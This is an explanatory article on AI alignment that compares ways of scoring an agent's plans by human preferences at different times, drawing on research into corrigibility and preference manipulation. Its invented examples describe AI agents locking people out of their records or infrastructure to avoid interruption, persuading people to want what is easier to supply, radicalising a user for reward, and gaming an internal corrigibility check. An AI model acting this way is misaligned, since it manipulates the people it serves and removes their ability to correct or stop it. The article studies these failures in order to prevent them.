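# Scoring plans by human preferences at the time of decision

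## What a plan's score measures, and whose preferences at what time

An AI system that plans needs a rule for ranking the courses of action it considers. AI alignment, the field concerned with making such systems act as the people they serve would want, offers many candidate rules. One of them scores each plan by how well the whole course of events it would cause, including the outcome, matches what those people prefer when the system chooses. Under that rule, leaving people delighted with something they would not have wanted beforehand does not raise a plan's score, unless they would already welcome that change in their preferences.

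Parts of this idea come from research on AI systems that accept correction, agents that interfere with their own reward signal (reward tampering), and people whose preferences change. No single paper founded it. These literatures do not share a notation, and the notation below matches none of them exactly.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing techniques model human preferences with one static reward function, a fixed formula that gives each step of the agent's behaviour a number, even though people's preferences change. In their opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Some time later, she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. A static reward function cannot record whether it describes her earlier or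 later preferences.

### Plans, histories and preferences

A plan, $\pi$, is a course of action that an agent compares with others before acting. A history, $h$, is everything that happens from the time of the decision, $t$, to the end of the period considered, $T$. It includes the agent's actions, the states of the world and any changes in what people want. Its last state is the end state, $s_T$. The principal is the person or group the agent serves and whose preferences count.

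The symbol $\theta_t$ stands for the principal's decision-time preferences, the ones held when the agent chooses the plan, and $\theta_T$ stands for those held at the end. Decision-time preferences include preferences about results, about how things are done, and about one's own later preferences. For example, a person can want, today, not to be talked into wanting something else. Carroll and colleagues count it as a limitation that their formalism expresses preferences of this last kind only indirectly, and they suggest letting reward functions rate the change from one reward function to another. A history that contains the later $\theta$'s allows this.

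They also use $\theta$ more broadly, for a "cognitive state" that includes beliefs and moods, because techniques that learn preferences from behaviour cannot cleanly separate a change of taste from a change of belief, or from the effect of having just eaten breakfast. Any working estimate of $\theta_t$ therefore partly mixes these together.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), to prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing. Such preferences put outcomes in order, but an order is not enough to compare plans with uncertain results. For example, an even gamble between outcomes rated 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even gamble between outcomes rated 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5, which is higher than the first.

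The standard remedy uses lotteries to measure distances. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a value of 3/4. These numbers can be used to calculate an expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability.

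With that, the central quantity is easy to write down. A score function here is a rule for ranking plans, and has nothing to do with the statistician's score function, the gradient of a log-likelihood. The decision-time score of a plan is

$$S_t(\pi) = E[V(h;\theta_t) \mid \pi]$$

where $V(h;\theta_t)$ is the value that decision-time preferences give to a history, and the expectation runs over all the histories that might follow if the agent carried out $\pi$.

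### Two separate choices

The formula specifies both what is rated and which date's preferences determine the rating, two things that are easy to confuse.

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. A preference over future states depends only on the world after the course of action is over, or long after. Other preferences may depend on anything, including what happens in the meantime. Byrnes borrows a stock example of irrationality, in which a restaurant customer endlessly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This wastes money if the customer cares about which pizza ends up on the table, but it is cheap entertainment if the customer enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen, which nobody could tell from the final pizza.

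Byrnes cites an argument by Rohin Shah that if preferences can range over entire histories, any behaviour is optimal for some preference. Rating the whole history therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour by itself. Any constraint has to come from $V$, and so depends on whose preferences $V$ expresses and when they hold them.

The idea of rating histories predates 2021. A commenter on the post pointed out that earlier technical papers on shutdown had defined their reward or utility functions over histories, and Byrnes conceded the point.

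Let $U(s_T;\theta)$ be the value that preferences $\theta$ give to an end state $s_T$. A score can rate either of two things, using preferences from any of three dates, so there are six score functions.

| Whose preferences | End state only | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at the decision | $E[U(s_T;\theta_t) \mid \pi]$ | $E[V(h;\theta_t) \mid \pi]$, the decision-time score |
| Those held later | $E[U(s_T;\theta_T) \mid \pi]$ | $E[V(h;\theta_T) \mid \pi]$ |
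| Those of one fixed date, for every decision | $E[U(s_T;\theta_0) \mid \pi]$ | $E[V(h;\theta_0) \mid \pi]$ |

The formulas in the middle row are future-time scores, and those in the bottom row are frozen scores. At the first decision, when $t = 0$, the top and bottom rows are identical. They differ only when the agent has to choose again after the principal's preferences have changed.

The middle row differs from the others because the plan can affect $\theta_T$, so the agent's choice of plan partly determines the standard used to score it. No plan can change $\theta_t$, which is already fixed when the plan begins, though the agent may be unsure what it is and may learn more by asking.

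Carroll and colleagues build their scores by adding up ratings of single steps. Their "real-time reward" is the sum over steps $k$ of $R_{\theta_k}(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1})$, which rates each step's state, action and next state by the preferences held at that step. "Final reward" uses the last preferences for every step, so it is a future-time score for the whole history. "Initial reward" uses the initial preferences for every step. It agrees with a decision-time score at the first decision and works as a frozen score if the agent keeps using it. They also describe a "myopic reward", which uses the preferences of the moment, as a decision-time score does, but rates only the next step instead of everything the plan would lead to.

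### Three plans for one set of accounts

In an invented example, Mara runs a bakery and asks an AI agent to put her accounts in order. Plan A is to work through the books openly with her and produce decent accounts. Plan B is to convince her that she really wants a rough one-page summary, and then supply it. Plan C is to lock her out of her records for a week, so that she can't check the work or stop it, and then hand back better accounts than plan A would produce.

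Mara rates the outcomes of plans A, B and C at 7, 2 and 9 under the preferences she holds at the time of the decision. Under the preferences she would hold afterwards, she would rate them at 7, 10 and 9, because plan B would have taught her to love the summary. The process term is the part of a score that depends on what happens while the agent carries out the plan, apart from the end state. It is +1 for A, −3 for B and −6 for C under her decision-time preferences, and +1, 0 and −6 under her later ones, because she would no longer mind having been persuaded but would still mind the week without her books. For simplicity, let the value of a history be the outcome rating plus the process term.

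| What the score rates, and by which preferences | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End state, later preferences | 7 | 10 | 9 | B |
| End state, decision-time preferences | 7 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Whole history, later preferences | 7 + 1 = 8 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 9 − 6 = 3 | B |
| Whole history, decision-time preferences | 7 + 1 = 8 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 9 − 6 = 3 | A |

Scoring only the end state by people's preferences at the time of decision rules out plan B but allows plan C. If the score instead covers the whole history but still uses later preferences, C is ruled out and B still ranks highest. Plan C illustrates, on a small scale, the contrast Byrnes draws between humans who "remain in control" and humans who "ultimately wind up in control". An agent could bring about the second by disempowering people now and handing power back much later, and a score based only on the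 end state would not distinguish this from people staying in control throughout.

The numbers were chosen to separate the cases, and modest changes would undo the pattern. If Mara minded the week's lockout by less than one point, plan C would come first even under the decision-time score, which would be right by her own preferences. If the persuaded Mara still resented being persuaded and rated it −3, plan B would total 7 under later preferences and lose to A's 8. So B wins in the third row only because the persuasion also changed her opinion of persuasion. The example doesn't show how often real agents have a plan like B or C available, or how real people would rate such plans.

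Suppose the attempt to persuade Mara works with probability $p$, and if it fails she keeps her old ratings and is left with a summary she values at 2. Scored by end state and later preferences, plan B is then worth $10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p$, which beats C's 9 only if $p$ exceeds 7/8. B's score therefore rises as the agent becomes more persuasive. The decision-time score for B stays at −1 whatever $p$ is, provided Mara dislikes the attempt equally whether or not it succeeds.

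The later-preference rows have a further difficulty, because B's 10 comes from a persuaded Mara and A's 7 from an unpersuaded one. Scales built from lotteries have no natural zero or unit, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people's numbers on them can't be compared without further assumptions. The same problem arises for two possible later selves of one person. Doubling all the persuaded Mara's ratings, for example, would represent her preferences just as well. A future-time score therefore needs a way to convert between such selves' scales before it can rank anything, whereas a decision-time score for a single principal puts every plan on one scale. If the principal is a group, the problem returns, since $V$ must combine several people's ratings even at a single date.

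The distinction between the two columns of score functions depends on what counts as a state. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of valuing whole trajectories has an equivalent in an ordinary decision problem where every state includes a complete record of the past and all the reward comes at the end. The two columns would then be the same, because the end state would contain the history. Here a state is the condition of the world at a time, so it reflects the lockout only through traces such as Mara's memory of it. Including $\theta$ in the state as well would not settle which $\theta$ to use for scoring. As Carroll and colleagues argue, somebody still has to choose.

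### Corrigibility and dynamic consistency

Plan C is also a failure of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, goal changes and shutdown by its principal without resisting or manipulating, and under plan C Mara cannot correct the agent, change its goals or shut it down for a week. Some definitions of corrigibility are broader than others. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases an influential list by Nate Soares and colleagues, which requires that the agent shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the original list also requires non-deception and the upkeep and repair of safety measures. It contrasts this list with a narrower definition by Thornley, which has two conditions, that the agent shut down when someone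 presses the button and that it not try to prevent or cause the pressing. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) treats corrigibility as a property of goals and calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels. Plan B can satisfy Thornley's two conditions, because persuading Mara need not involve a shutdown button, but still fail any definition that forbids manipulation.

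People are dynamically consistent if the plan they judge best now is still the one they judge best when its later steps come due, provided they have learned nothing unforeseen in between. People are often inconsistent in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who firmly plans to save for retirement but, as each contribution approaches, prefers to spend the money on one more trivial indulgence. Her preference changes only because the indulgence is closer, since she has learned nothing new.

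Alice's second request shows how the property affects the choice of score. A frozen score dated to her first request ranks every later plan by what she wanted that day, so how it ranks the fast food can change only if the agent learns something unexpected about the world. A decision-time score uses what she prefers when she makes the second request, including any wish she still has to be held to her word, so it can conflict with the score the agent used before.

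## How a score can cover both the process and the outcome

To calculate a decision-time score, an agent needs a way to rate the course of events as well as the result. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes sketches a "corrigible paperclip maximizer" that does this with two separate ratings. It is a variation on the well-known thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

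The agent generates possible plans. It rates how well each plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and, separately, how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two ratings, by a weighted average or something more complicated, and picks a plan that does well on both.

The second rating guards against an AI that cares only about creating the future states its overseer would prefer. Byrnes points out that such an AI might resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take his brain apart to learn exactly which states he preferred, and then create them. He concludes that if people care about more than future states, it is foolish to build AIs that care about nothing else.

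The sketch doesn't specify whose idea of control the second rating is based on, or when that person holds it. A decision-time score would use the principal's idea at the time of the decision. Her preferences would also determine how the two ratings combine, because they include how much control she would give up for a better result.

### Remaining in control and winding up in control

Let $c_k$ be 1 if people are in control at step $k$ of a history and 0 if they aren't. Whether they ultimately wind up in control depends only on $c_T$. Whether they remain in control depends on

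$$\min(c_t, c_{t+1}, \dots, c_T)$$

which is 1 only if they are in control at every step. Now take two histories that finish in the same end state, one with control values 1, 1, 1 and the other with 1, 0, 1. Any function of the end state gives both histories the same number, so no ranking of end states can favour the first.

One commenter objected that a preference for being in control at all future times is still a preference about the future. Byrnes classifies preferences by which times matter to the decision. By his definition, an agent that cares about the world in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD still has preferences purely over future states, as long as the times during its course of action play no big role in the decision. The same preference can therefore count as purely over future states or not, depending on how long the plan lasts.

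Another commenter imagined a world with a logbook that records every event. A preference about the book's final contents could then replace a preference about the whole history. Byrnes replied that if the agent can tamper with the book, it will, and people lose their protection. He added that a book nobody can tamper with is just one way of building an agent that cares about histories. He gave a similar answer to the point that the exact final position of every atom determines everything that came before, because the laws of physics are reversible. A preference for telling the truth now would become an unfathomably complicated preference about atoms later, and he called the equivalence an irrelevant technicality.

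Byrnes expects future AIs to match plans against concepts they have learned, not against a formula for control written by programmers. People easily recognise one concept of this kind, "going to the football game", which combines present actions, later actions and expectations about what will happen during and after the game.

The value of $c_k$ in the formula above is hard to determine, because whether people are in control at some moment depends on what would happen if they tried to stop the agent, and in most histories nobody tries. Byrnes suggested a ranking in which the best outcome is that he doesn't press the off-switch, the second best is that he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that he presses it and the AI stays on. A commenter answered that an AI with this ranking has a reason to manipulate him over whether he presses the switch. The ranking depends on whether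 the press and the shutdown occur together, but he presumably wants the press to cause the shutdown.

Byrnes then proposed rating histories from a God's-eye view that includes what the AI's own algorithm is trying to do. The commenter saw a self-reference problem, because the agent would have to rate histories that include its own rating process. Byrnes said that the concept in his sketch would involve causality, counterfactuals and self-reference, which can't be expressed as a list of ones and zeros.

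### Adding the ratings or setting a minimum

A commenter asked Byrnes how the agent should combine its ratings, and whether giving the process rating enough weight to keep the agent safe would make the agent useless.

In a hypothetical example, a town asks an AI agent to repair its water mains. Under the open plan, the engineers can interrupt the work at any time. This plan has an outcome rating of 60 and a control rating of 0.95, where control is rated from 0 to 1. Under the sealed plan, the agent locks the engineers out until it has finished, so this plan has a control rating of only 0.2. In the table, its outcome rating is 100 in one version and 300 in another.

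| Rule for combining outcome $o$ and control $c$ | Open plan | Sealed plan, outcome 100 | Sealed plan, outcome 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $o + 100c$ | 155 | 120 | 320 |
| Product, $o \times c$ | 57 | 20 | 60 |
| Best outcome among plans with $c \geq 0.9$ | 60 | not eligible | not eligible |

The weighted sum takes 75 points off the sealed plan for its loss of control, so the agent locks the engineers out whenever doing so improves the outcome rating by more than 75. With a general weight $w$, a breach wins if the gain in outcome exceeds $w$ times the loss of control. A higher weight raises the gain required, but if the outcome rating has no upper limit, as with a count of paperclips, a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty at any weight. A ceiling on the outcome rating limits the possible gain. If the ceiling were 300, any weight above 320 would keep the open plan ahead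 of the sealed one, though preventing a breach with a smaller loss of control would take a larger weight.

Multiplying the ratings only changes how high the sealed plan's outcome rating must be for it to win, which here is anything above 285. The same commenter considered multiplication and expected it to go wrong under strong optimisation.

The threshold rejects the sealed plan however good its outcome is. But it gives the agent no reason to leave people more control than the minimum, so the agent would let the control rating fall from 0.95 to 0.9 for one extra point of outcome. The threshold also applies to each plan separately. If each of ten successive plans left people with 90% of the control they had before it, they would end up with about 35% of their original control. The commenter worried similarly about actions that don't individually seem too unhelpful but eventually disempower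 people.

Setting a minimum on expected control can also make an agent dynamically inconsistent. Suppose there is also a shortcut with outcome 70 and control 0.85, which is below the minimum. The agent could toss a coin, taking the shortcut on heads and the open plan on tails. The expected ratings are then 65 and 0.9, so the coin toss meets the minimum and ranks above the open plan. If the coin lands heads, however, the rule forbids the shortcut, and the agent abandons its plan although nothing unforeseen has happened.

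The rule also violates the independence axiom, which *There are no coherence theorems* states in its account of expected utility. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds. The threshold rule ranks the open plan above the shortcut, but ranks a coin toss between the two above the open plan for certain. No value function $V(h;\theta_t)$ can produce that ranking through its expected values, so a threshold on expected control is not, strictly, a decision-time score as defined earlier.

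Applying the minimum to every possible history avoids the inconsistency but forbids almost everything, because almost any plan has some small chance of a breach. A large finite penalty $K$ for each breach would fit the formula, but a plan with probability $p$ of a breach then loses $pK$, which a large enough gain in outcome can again offset. A weighted sum therefore misrepresents a principal who would accept no gain in exchange for losing control. Most people would probably accept some risk of losing it, though, and an absolute ban misrepresents them.

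### What the coherence arguments assume

One influential argument seems to leave little room for rating the process. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of values will waste things it cares about. His first example is a pizza customer with cyclic preferences, who pays to end up where she started. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases, called money pumps, to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational.

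Yudkowsky also describes a trader who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she hadn't traded, she would have had three more apples and the same number of oranges. He calls her strategy dominated, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better.

As with the pizzas, this is a mistake only if she cares about what she ends up with. Byrnes accuses Yudkowsky of sneaking in this kind of assumption. The accusation fits the pizza example better than some of the others. In Yudkowsky's example of a hospital administrator with a fixed budget, he stipulates that the man cares only about the number of lives saved, and explicitly says that logic alone can't prove he must.

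The missing assumption doesn't follow from the mathematics. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, the standard theorem that derives expected utility from axioms about preferences makes no reference to exploitation or dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are separate attempts to defend the axioms.

Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour is optimal for some preference over whole histories. His proof assigns a utility of 1 to the action an agent would take after each possible history and 0 to every other action, so the agent always gets the highest possible total. Even a robot that only wiggles its arm maximises the utility function built this way from its own behaviour.

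*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The claim in her title, that there is a force, is weaker than a claim that coherent agents must have goals, and it is compatible with Shah's construction.

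To predict what an agent with a score over histories will do, we need to know something about the score independently of the behaviour we want to predict. Shah's construction doesn't provide this, because it derives the utilities from the agent's actions. Byrnes, by contrast, has in mind a planning agent whose algorithm includes its preferences. If the town's engineers know that their agent adds outcome to 100 times control, they can predict that it won't lock them out for a gain of 70 points but will for a gain of 80. This prediction has content because it could turn out to be wrong. For a decision-time score, the independent evidence has to come from what the principal says and chooses.

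Predicting an agent's behavior takes much less information when its preferences are about the distant future. Byrnes observes that if an agent acts optimally to shape the world in ten years, an observer can guess that it has a goal without knowing which one. The agent would almost certainly seek power, because power helps with most goals. An agent that cares about the world five seconds from now would seek power much less, and one that cares only about what it is doing at the moment wouldn't seek it at all. Adding a process term to a long-term goal therefore weakens the general prediction that the agent will seek power, which safety researchers find alarming, but predicting what it will do instead requires knowing its score in more detail.

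### Objections to the sketch

The agent's concept of control might fail in situations unlike any it learned from. Byrnes suggests that an AI could learn the concept as people do, from books and videos, and notice when the ideas that make it up no longer fit together. It could then lower the plan's score or ask a human. He calls this a "very important and hard and open question" and doesn't claim to have answered it, though he knows of no argument that this problem dooms the approach.

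A commenter objected that if a recogniser inside the AI judges whether a plan is corrigible, the part that makes plans work will treat fooling the recogniser as one more requirement. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, an imaginary campaigner who wants to save the rainforest. Her concept of saving it is in her head, but she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. However, Sally and her colleague Ahmed might disagree about whether the rainforest would be saved if every tree and animal were moved to another planet, or if it were razed and then simulated atom by atom. Each could see the other as exploiting a flawed definition.

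Sally's refusal of the machine is a good answer to the idea that an agent must want to deceive itself, but it doesn't help with unintended errors in the concept. A planner that searches thousands of plans will tend to find these errors, so the plan with the highest control rating is quite likely to be overrated.

The agent might also build a successor that lacks the process term, or remove the term from itself. Byrnes answers that a deliberate plan to do so would get a very poor control rating, so the agent wouldn't choose it. He admits that this doesn't rule out the agent doing it by accident.

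Another problem is competition from AIs that care only about outcomes. Byrnes thinks his agent could still invent things, debug its own code and carry out long plans, since humans have preferences of both kinds and they invented rocket engines. He concedes that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them, but treats this as a fact about the strategic landscape rather than a flaw in the design. An AI that wants humans to flourish is likewise at a disadvantage against one that is free to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machines rusting. Byrnes has to concede this, because excluding plans can never improve the best available outcome. In the water-mains case, the threshold loses the agent up to 240 points. Whether that loss matters depends on whether anyone else is running an agent without a threshold, which the sketch doesn't resolve.

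The most persistent critic asked for a mathematical version of the proposal. This commenter argued that if the proposal works, its supporters should be able to write out the utility function for "the human remains in control" in a toy environment. Without this, the commenter argued, the AI's intended preferences may conflict without anyone noticing. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on corrigibility, had tried harder and more concretely and had failed.

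The commenter ADifferentAnonymous pointed out to Byrnes that earlier formal work already rated histories. The paper on Stuart Armstrong's "indifference" method, which tries to make an AI indifferent to whether people shut it down, defines reward on histories. The 2015 corrigibility paper defines utility over a first action, an observation and a second action, which make up the full history of its three-step scenario. A paper on interruptibility gives a reward at every step. These approaches therefore didn't lack a way to rate histories, but Byrnes still saw a gap in the indifference method, because an agent built that way apparently wouldn't repair a broken off-switch. Another commenter, who had published on such methods, considered the problem of making them work largely closed.

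Byrnes does regard the use of fuzzy, learned concepts that extend over time as foreign to the earlier formalisms. He said that nobody knows how to formalise them, and that he wouldn't publish a formalisation if he had one, because the information could be dangerous. Human brains show that such concepts are possible. He also said that the post was a rebuttal to the claim that this line of research is fundamentally doomed, and that he didn't need a working plan to make it. The critic was not persuaded, and pointed out that useful abstract concepts such as probability and force usually have simple mathematical cores.

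Byrnes's defence holds for the limited claim he makes, but the sketch is a much weaker case for building the agent. The formula with $c_k$ defines "remain" in one line for a toy world, and nearly all the work still to be done is in deciding when $c_k$ is 1.

### Byrnes's later view

In his exchange with the critic in about 2025, Byrnes said he was "somewhat more skeptical" of the approach than he had been in March 2023, when he wrote a longer post about motivating an AI with learned concepts. In a note he added to the 2021 post, he also says there are very good reasons to expect powerful future AIs to act on preferences about the distant future. He disagrees with the idea that these must be their only preferences.

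*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) is more pessimistic about alignment in general. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that gets its competence from reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal shapes behaviour, and none from imitating people. Without some conceptual breakthrough, he argues, such an AI will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether anyone lives or dies. He thinks a reward function might make the AI value kindness and following norms for their own sake, but nobody yet knows how to write one. This makes the learned concept of control harder to rely on, because an AI can understand what people mean by being in control and still not want to leave them in control.

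He hasn't given up the distinction behind the sketch. *Foom & Doom 2* lists "consequentialist preferences" among three points on which he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. It also describes an "Internal Competition Argument", according to which an AI that starts with mixed preferences will reflect on them and end up caring only about outcomes. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* said this argument was the closest of those there to one they believed, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed that all of a superintelligence's preferences would concern future outcomes. The critic of the 2021 post had suggested one way the competition might go, in which the part of the agent that pursues outcomes could exploit an incoherent process rating like a money pump until outcomes decide nearly everything. A coherent process rating would prevent that particular exploitation, which is another reason to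 work out the mathematics missing from the sketch.

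## Why scoring by future preferences rewards changing them

In the bakery example, persuading Mara to love a rough summary came first whenever her later preferences did the scoring. A little algebra shows where that advantage comes from. The value of an end state by later preferences always splits into two parts:

$$E[U(s_T;\theta_T)\mid\pi] = E[U(s_T;\theta_t)\mid\pi] + E[U(s_T;\theta_T)-U(s_T;\theta_t)\mid\pi]$$

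The first part is the result's value to the principal under the preferences she has when the agent chooses. The second part, the shift term, is the value the result gains or loses because her preferences have changed by the time she rates it. Mara's summary was worth 10 to her afterwards, of which 2 was its value under her original preferences and 8 was the shift term. The shift term was zero for the open plan and the lockout, since neither changed how she rated accounts.

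A decision-time score replaces $\theta_T$ with $\theta_t$, so the shift term becomes $U(s_T;\theta_t)-U(s_T;\theta_t)$, which is zero for every plan. The same split works for whole histories if $V$ replaces $U$.

To see how much persuasion a future-time score would favour, let $x$ be the effort the agent diverts from the work into persuading the principal. Treat the quality of the result, $s$, and her preferences, $\theta$, as single numbers that depend on $x$. The score then changes with $x$ at the rate

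$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial s}\frac{ds}{dx} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta}\frac{d\theta}{dx}$$

The first product is negative if persuasion takes time away from the accounts, and the second is positive if persuasion makes her easier to please. The agent keeps persuading her as long as the gain exceeds the loss. A decision-time score lacks the second product, but it can still favour persuasion if a persuaded principal would act in ways that improve the result.

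The shift term can be negative too. Suppose a bookkeeping course would make Mara more demanding about her accounts. A future-time score based on the end state would count that against any plan that included the course, even if she was looking forward to it.

### A decision problem with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues study this incentive with a formal model that they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. A DR-MDP has a whole family of reward functions, $R_\theta$, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ that the person might be in. Its transition function,

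$$\mathcal{T}(s_{k+1},\theta_{k+1}\mid s_k,\theta_k,a_k)$$

lets an action $a_k$ change the person as well as the world.

Each $R_\theta$ can rate any step, including steps that occur while the person is in another cognitive state. This reflects the fact that people have opinions about how others should treat them if they change. The model doesn't specify which state's ratings count. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions in every situation) is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In that case, the designer has to choose an objective, a way of valuing whole trajectories.

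They define influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing. Under that inaction policy, the person's cognitive state would follow some probability distribution over time, which they call its natural evolution. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy optimal under it influences the person.

This definition also counts side effects. Suppose an agent's only objective is to act as randomly as possible, and its random behaviour happens to change people's preferences. Under this definition, the agent has an incentive for influence even though it gains nothing from the change. Earlier definitions based on causal diagrams would exclude this case. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because accidental influence can also do harm. However, it covers more than the shift term, which gives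 an agent a reason to change preferences in order to raise the score.

The comparison with inaction can be hard to define. A recommender system has to show something, and in one example the choice of default content is admittedly somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates a single step as follows.

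| Bob's cognitive state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Under real-time reward, which uses the preferences he holds at each step, doing nothing for $n$ steps scores $10n$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later one, for a total of $100n-200$, which is larger once $n$ is at least 3. The totals for exactly three steps depend heavily on whose ratings count.

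| Preferences that rate all three steps | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each step (real-time reward) | 30 | 100 |
| Those held at the end (final reward) | 30 | 300 |
| Those held at the start (initial reward) | 30 | −300 |

Three rounds of conspiracy theories are worth −300 by Bob's original preferences. The shift in his preferences adds 400 under real-time reward and 600 under final reward. Final reward favours converting him even with only one step, because the converted Bob rates the conversion at 100.

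Carroll and colleagues prove a result about real-time reward for finite, deterministic problems with two possible reward functions and a one-way change from one to the other. If some policy has a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy has without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can change back, but the same comparison applies, with 100 per step after the change and 10 without it.

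A defender of real-time reward might say that Bob's −100 is too small a penalty. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, the penalty should grow with the time he would spend as one. One reply is that the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the escalation would never end.

In another of their examples, the person's initial self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing, but the agent chooses influence because it earns more real-time reward. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Subtracting 20 from all the influenced self's ratings would remove the incentive for influence without changing that self's preferences.

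Carroll and colleagues think the agent should respect the judgement shared by the person's selves before and after the change. One could argue instead that the higher scores reflect a happier person, whom the agent is right to create.

### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight objectives, including the three in Bob's table.

| Objective | Preferences used | Influence it invites | Caution it imposes |
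|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Changes that make later steps easier to satisfy | None |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Any change that improves the person's view of the whole trajectory | None |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Keeping people as they were, and changes that come with what they first wanted | Holds people to their old wishes |
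| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at each step without the AI | Changes favoured by those preferences | Gives up on helping people's preferences improve beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, which must follow their natural evolution | None | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, for the next step only | Influence that pays off at once | Gives up planning ahead |
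| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Changes that serve this set, even changes away from it | Depends on the set chosen |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold | Only influence under policies that no possible self rates below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Several familiar training methods resemble objectives near the top of the table. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning usually treat a click as a reward, and a click reflects the person's state of mind at that moment, as in real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare finished responses and a language model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to final reward if each word or word fragment counts as a step, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.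 If a whole response counts as one step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward.

Looking only one step ahead would protect Bob, because converting him takes three steps to raise the score. It wouldn't protect a reader from clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and leaves her disillusioned later. A longer horizon takes that disillusionment into account, which is partly why YouTube explored one, but it also lets a system learn slower kinds of influence. In one constructed case, influence is optimal for every horizon from 6 to 15 steps and no others.

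A system can also be less short-sighted than it looks. Suppose a recommender picks each video for its predicted effect on the length of the whole viewing session, and its developers keep retraining the predictor on the results. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will end up behaving like a system that plans over the whole session.

Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both use the person's natural evolution as a reference point. Natural shifts reward protects Bob, who would have stayed in his natural state, but it still rewards any influence that a person's natural preferences favour. Constrained real-time reward rules out influence directly, which makes doing nothing the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples.

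Privileged reward leaves the designer with the difficult task of deciding which preferences are correct. One candidate from the literature is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can observe those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids that choice by giving every possible self a veto. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could reach. It then excludes any allowed policy if another allowed policy is better for one self and no worse for the rest. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could encourage either. All three possible Taylors rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so encouraging either career is acceptable. For Bob, only inaction is acceptable. ParetoUD doesn't require the selves' ratings to share a scale, but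 it also gives a veto to reachable selves that nobody would want to become.

### Rating everything by initial preferences

Initial reward deserves the most attention because, at the first decision, it differs from a decision-time score only in having to add up ratings of separate steps.

Ignoring later preferences seems as if it should remove any reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues argue that it doesn't.

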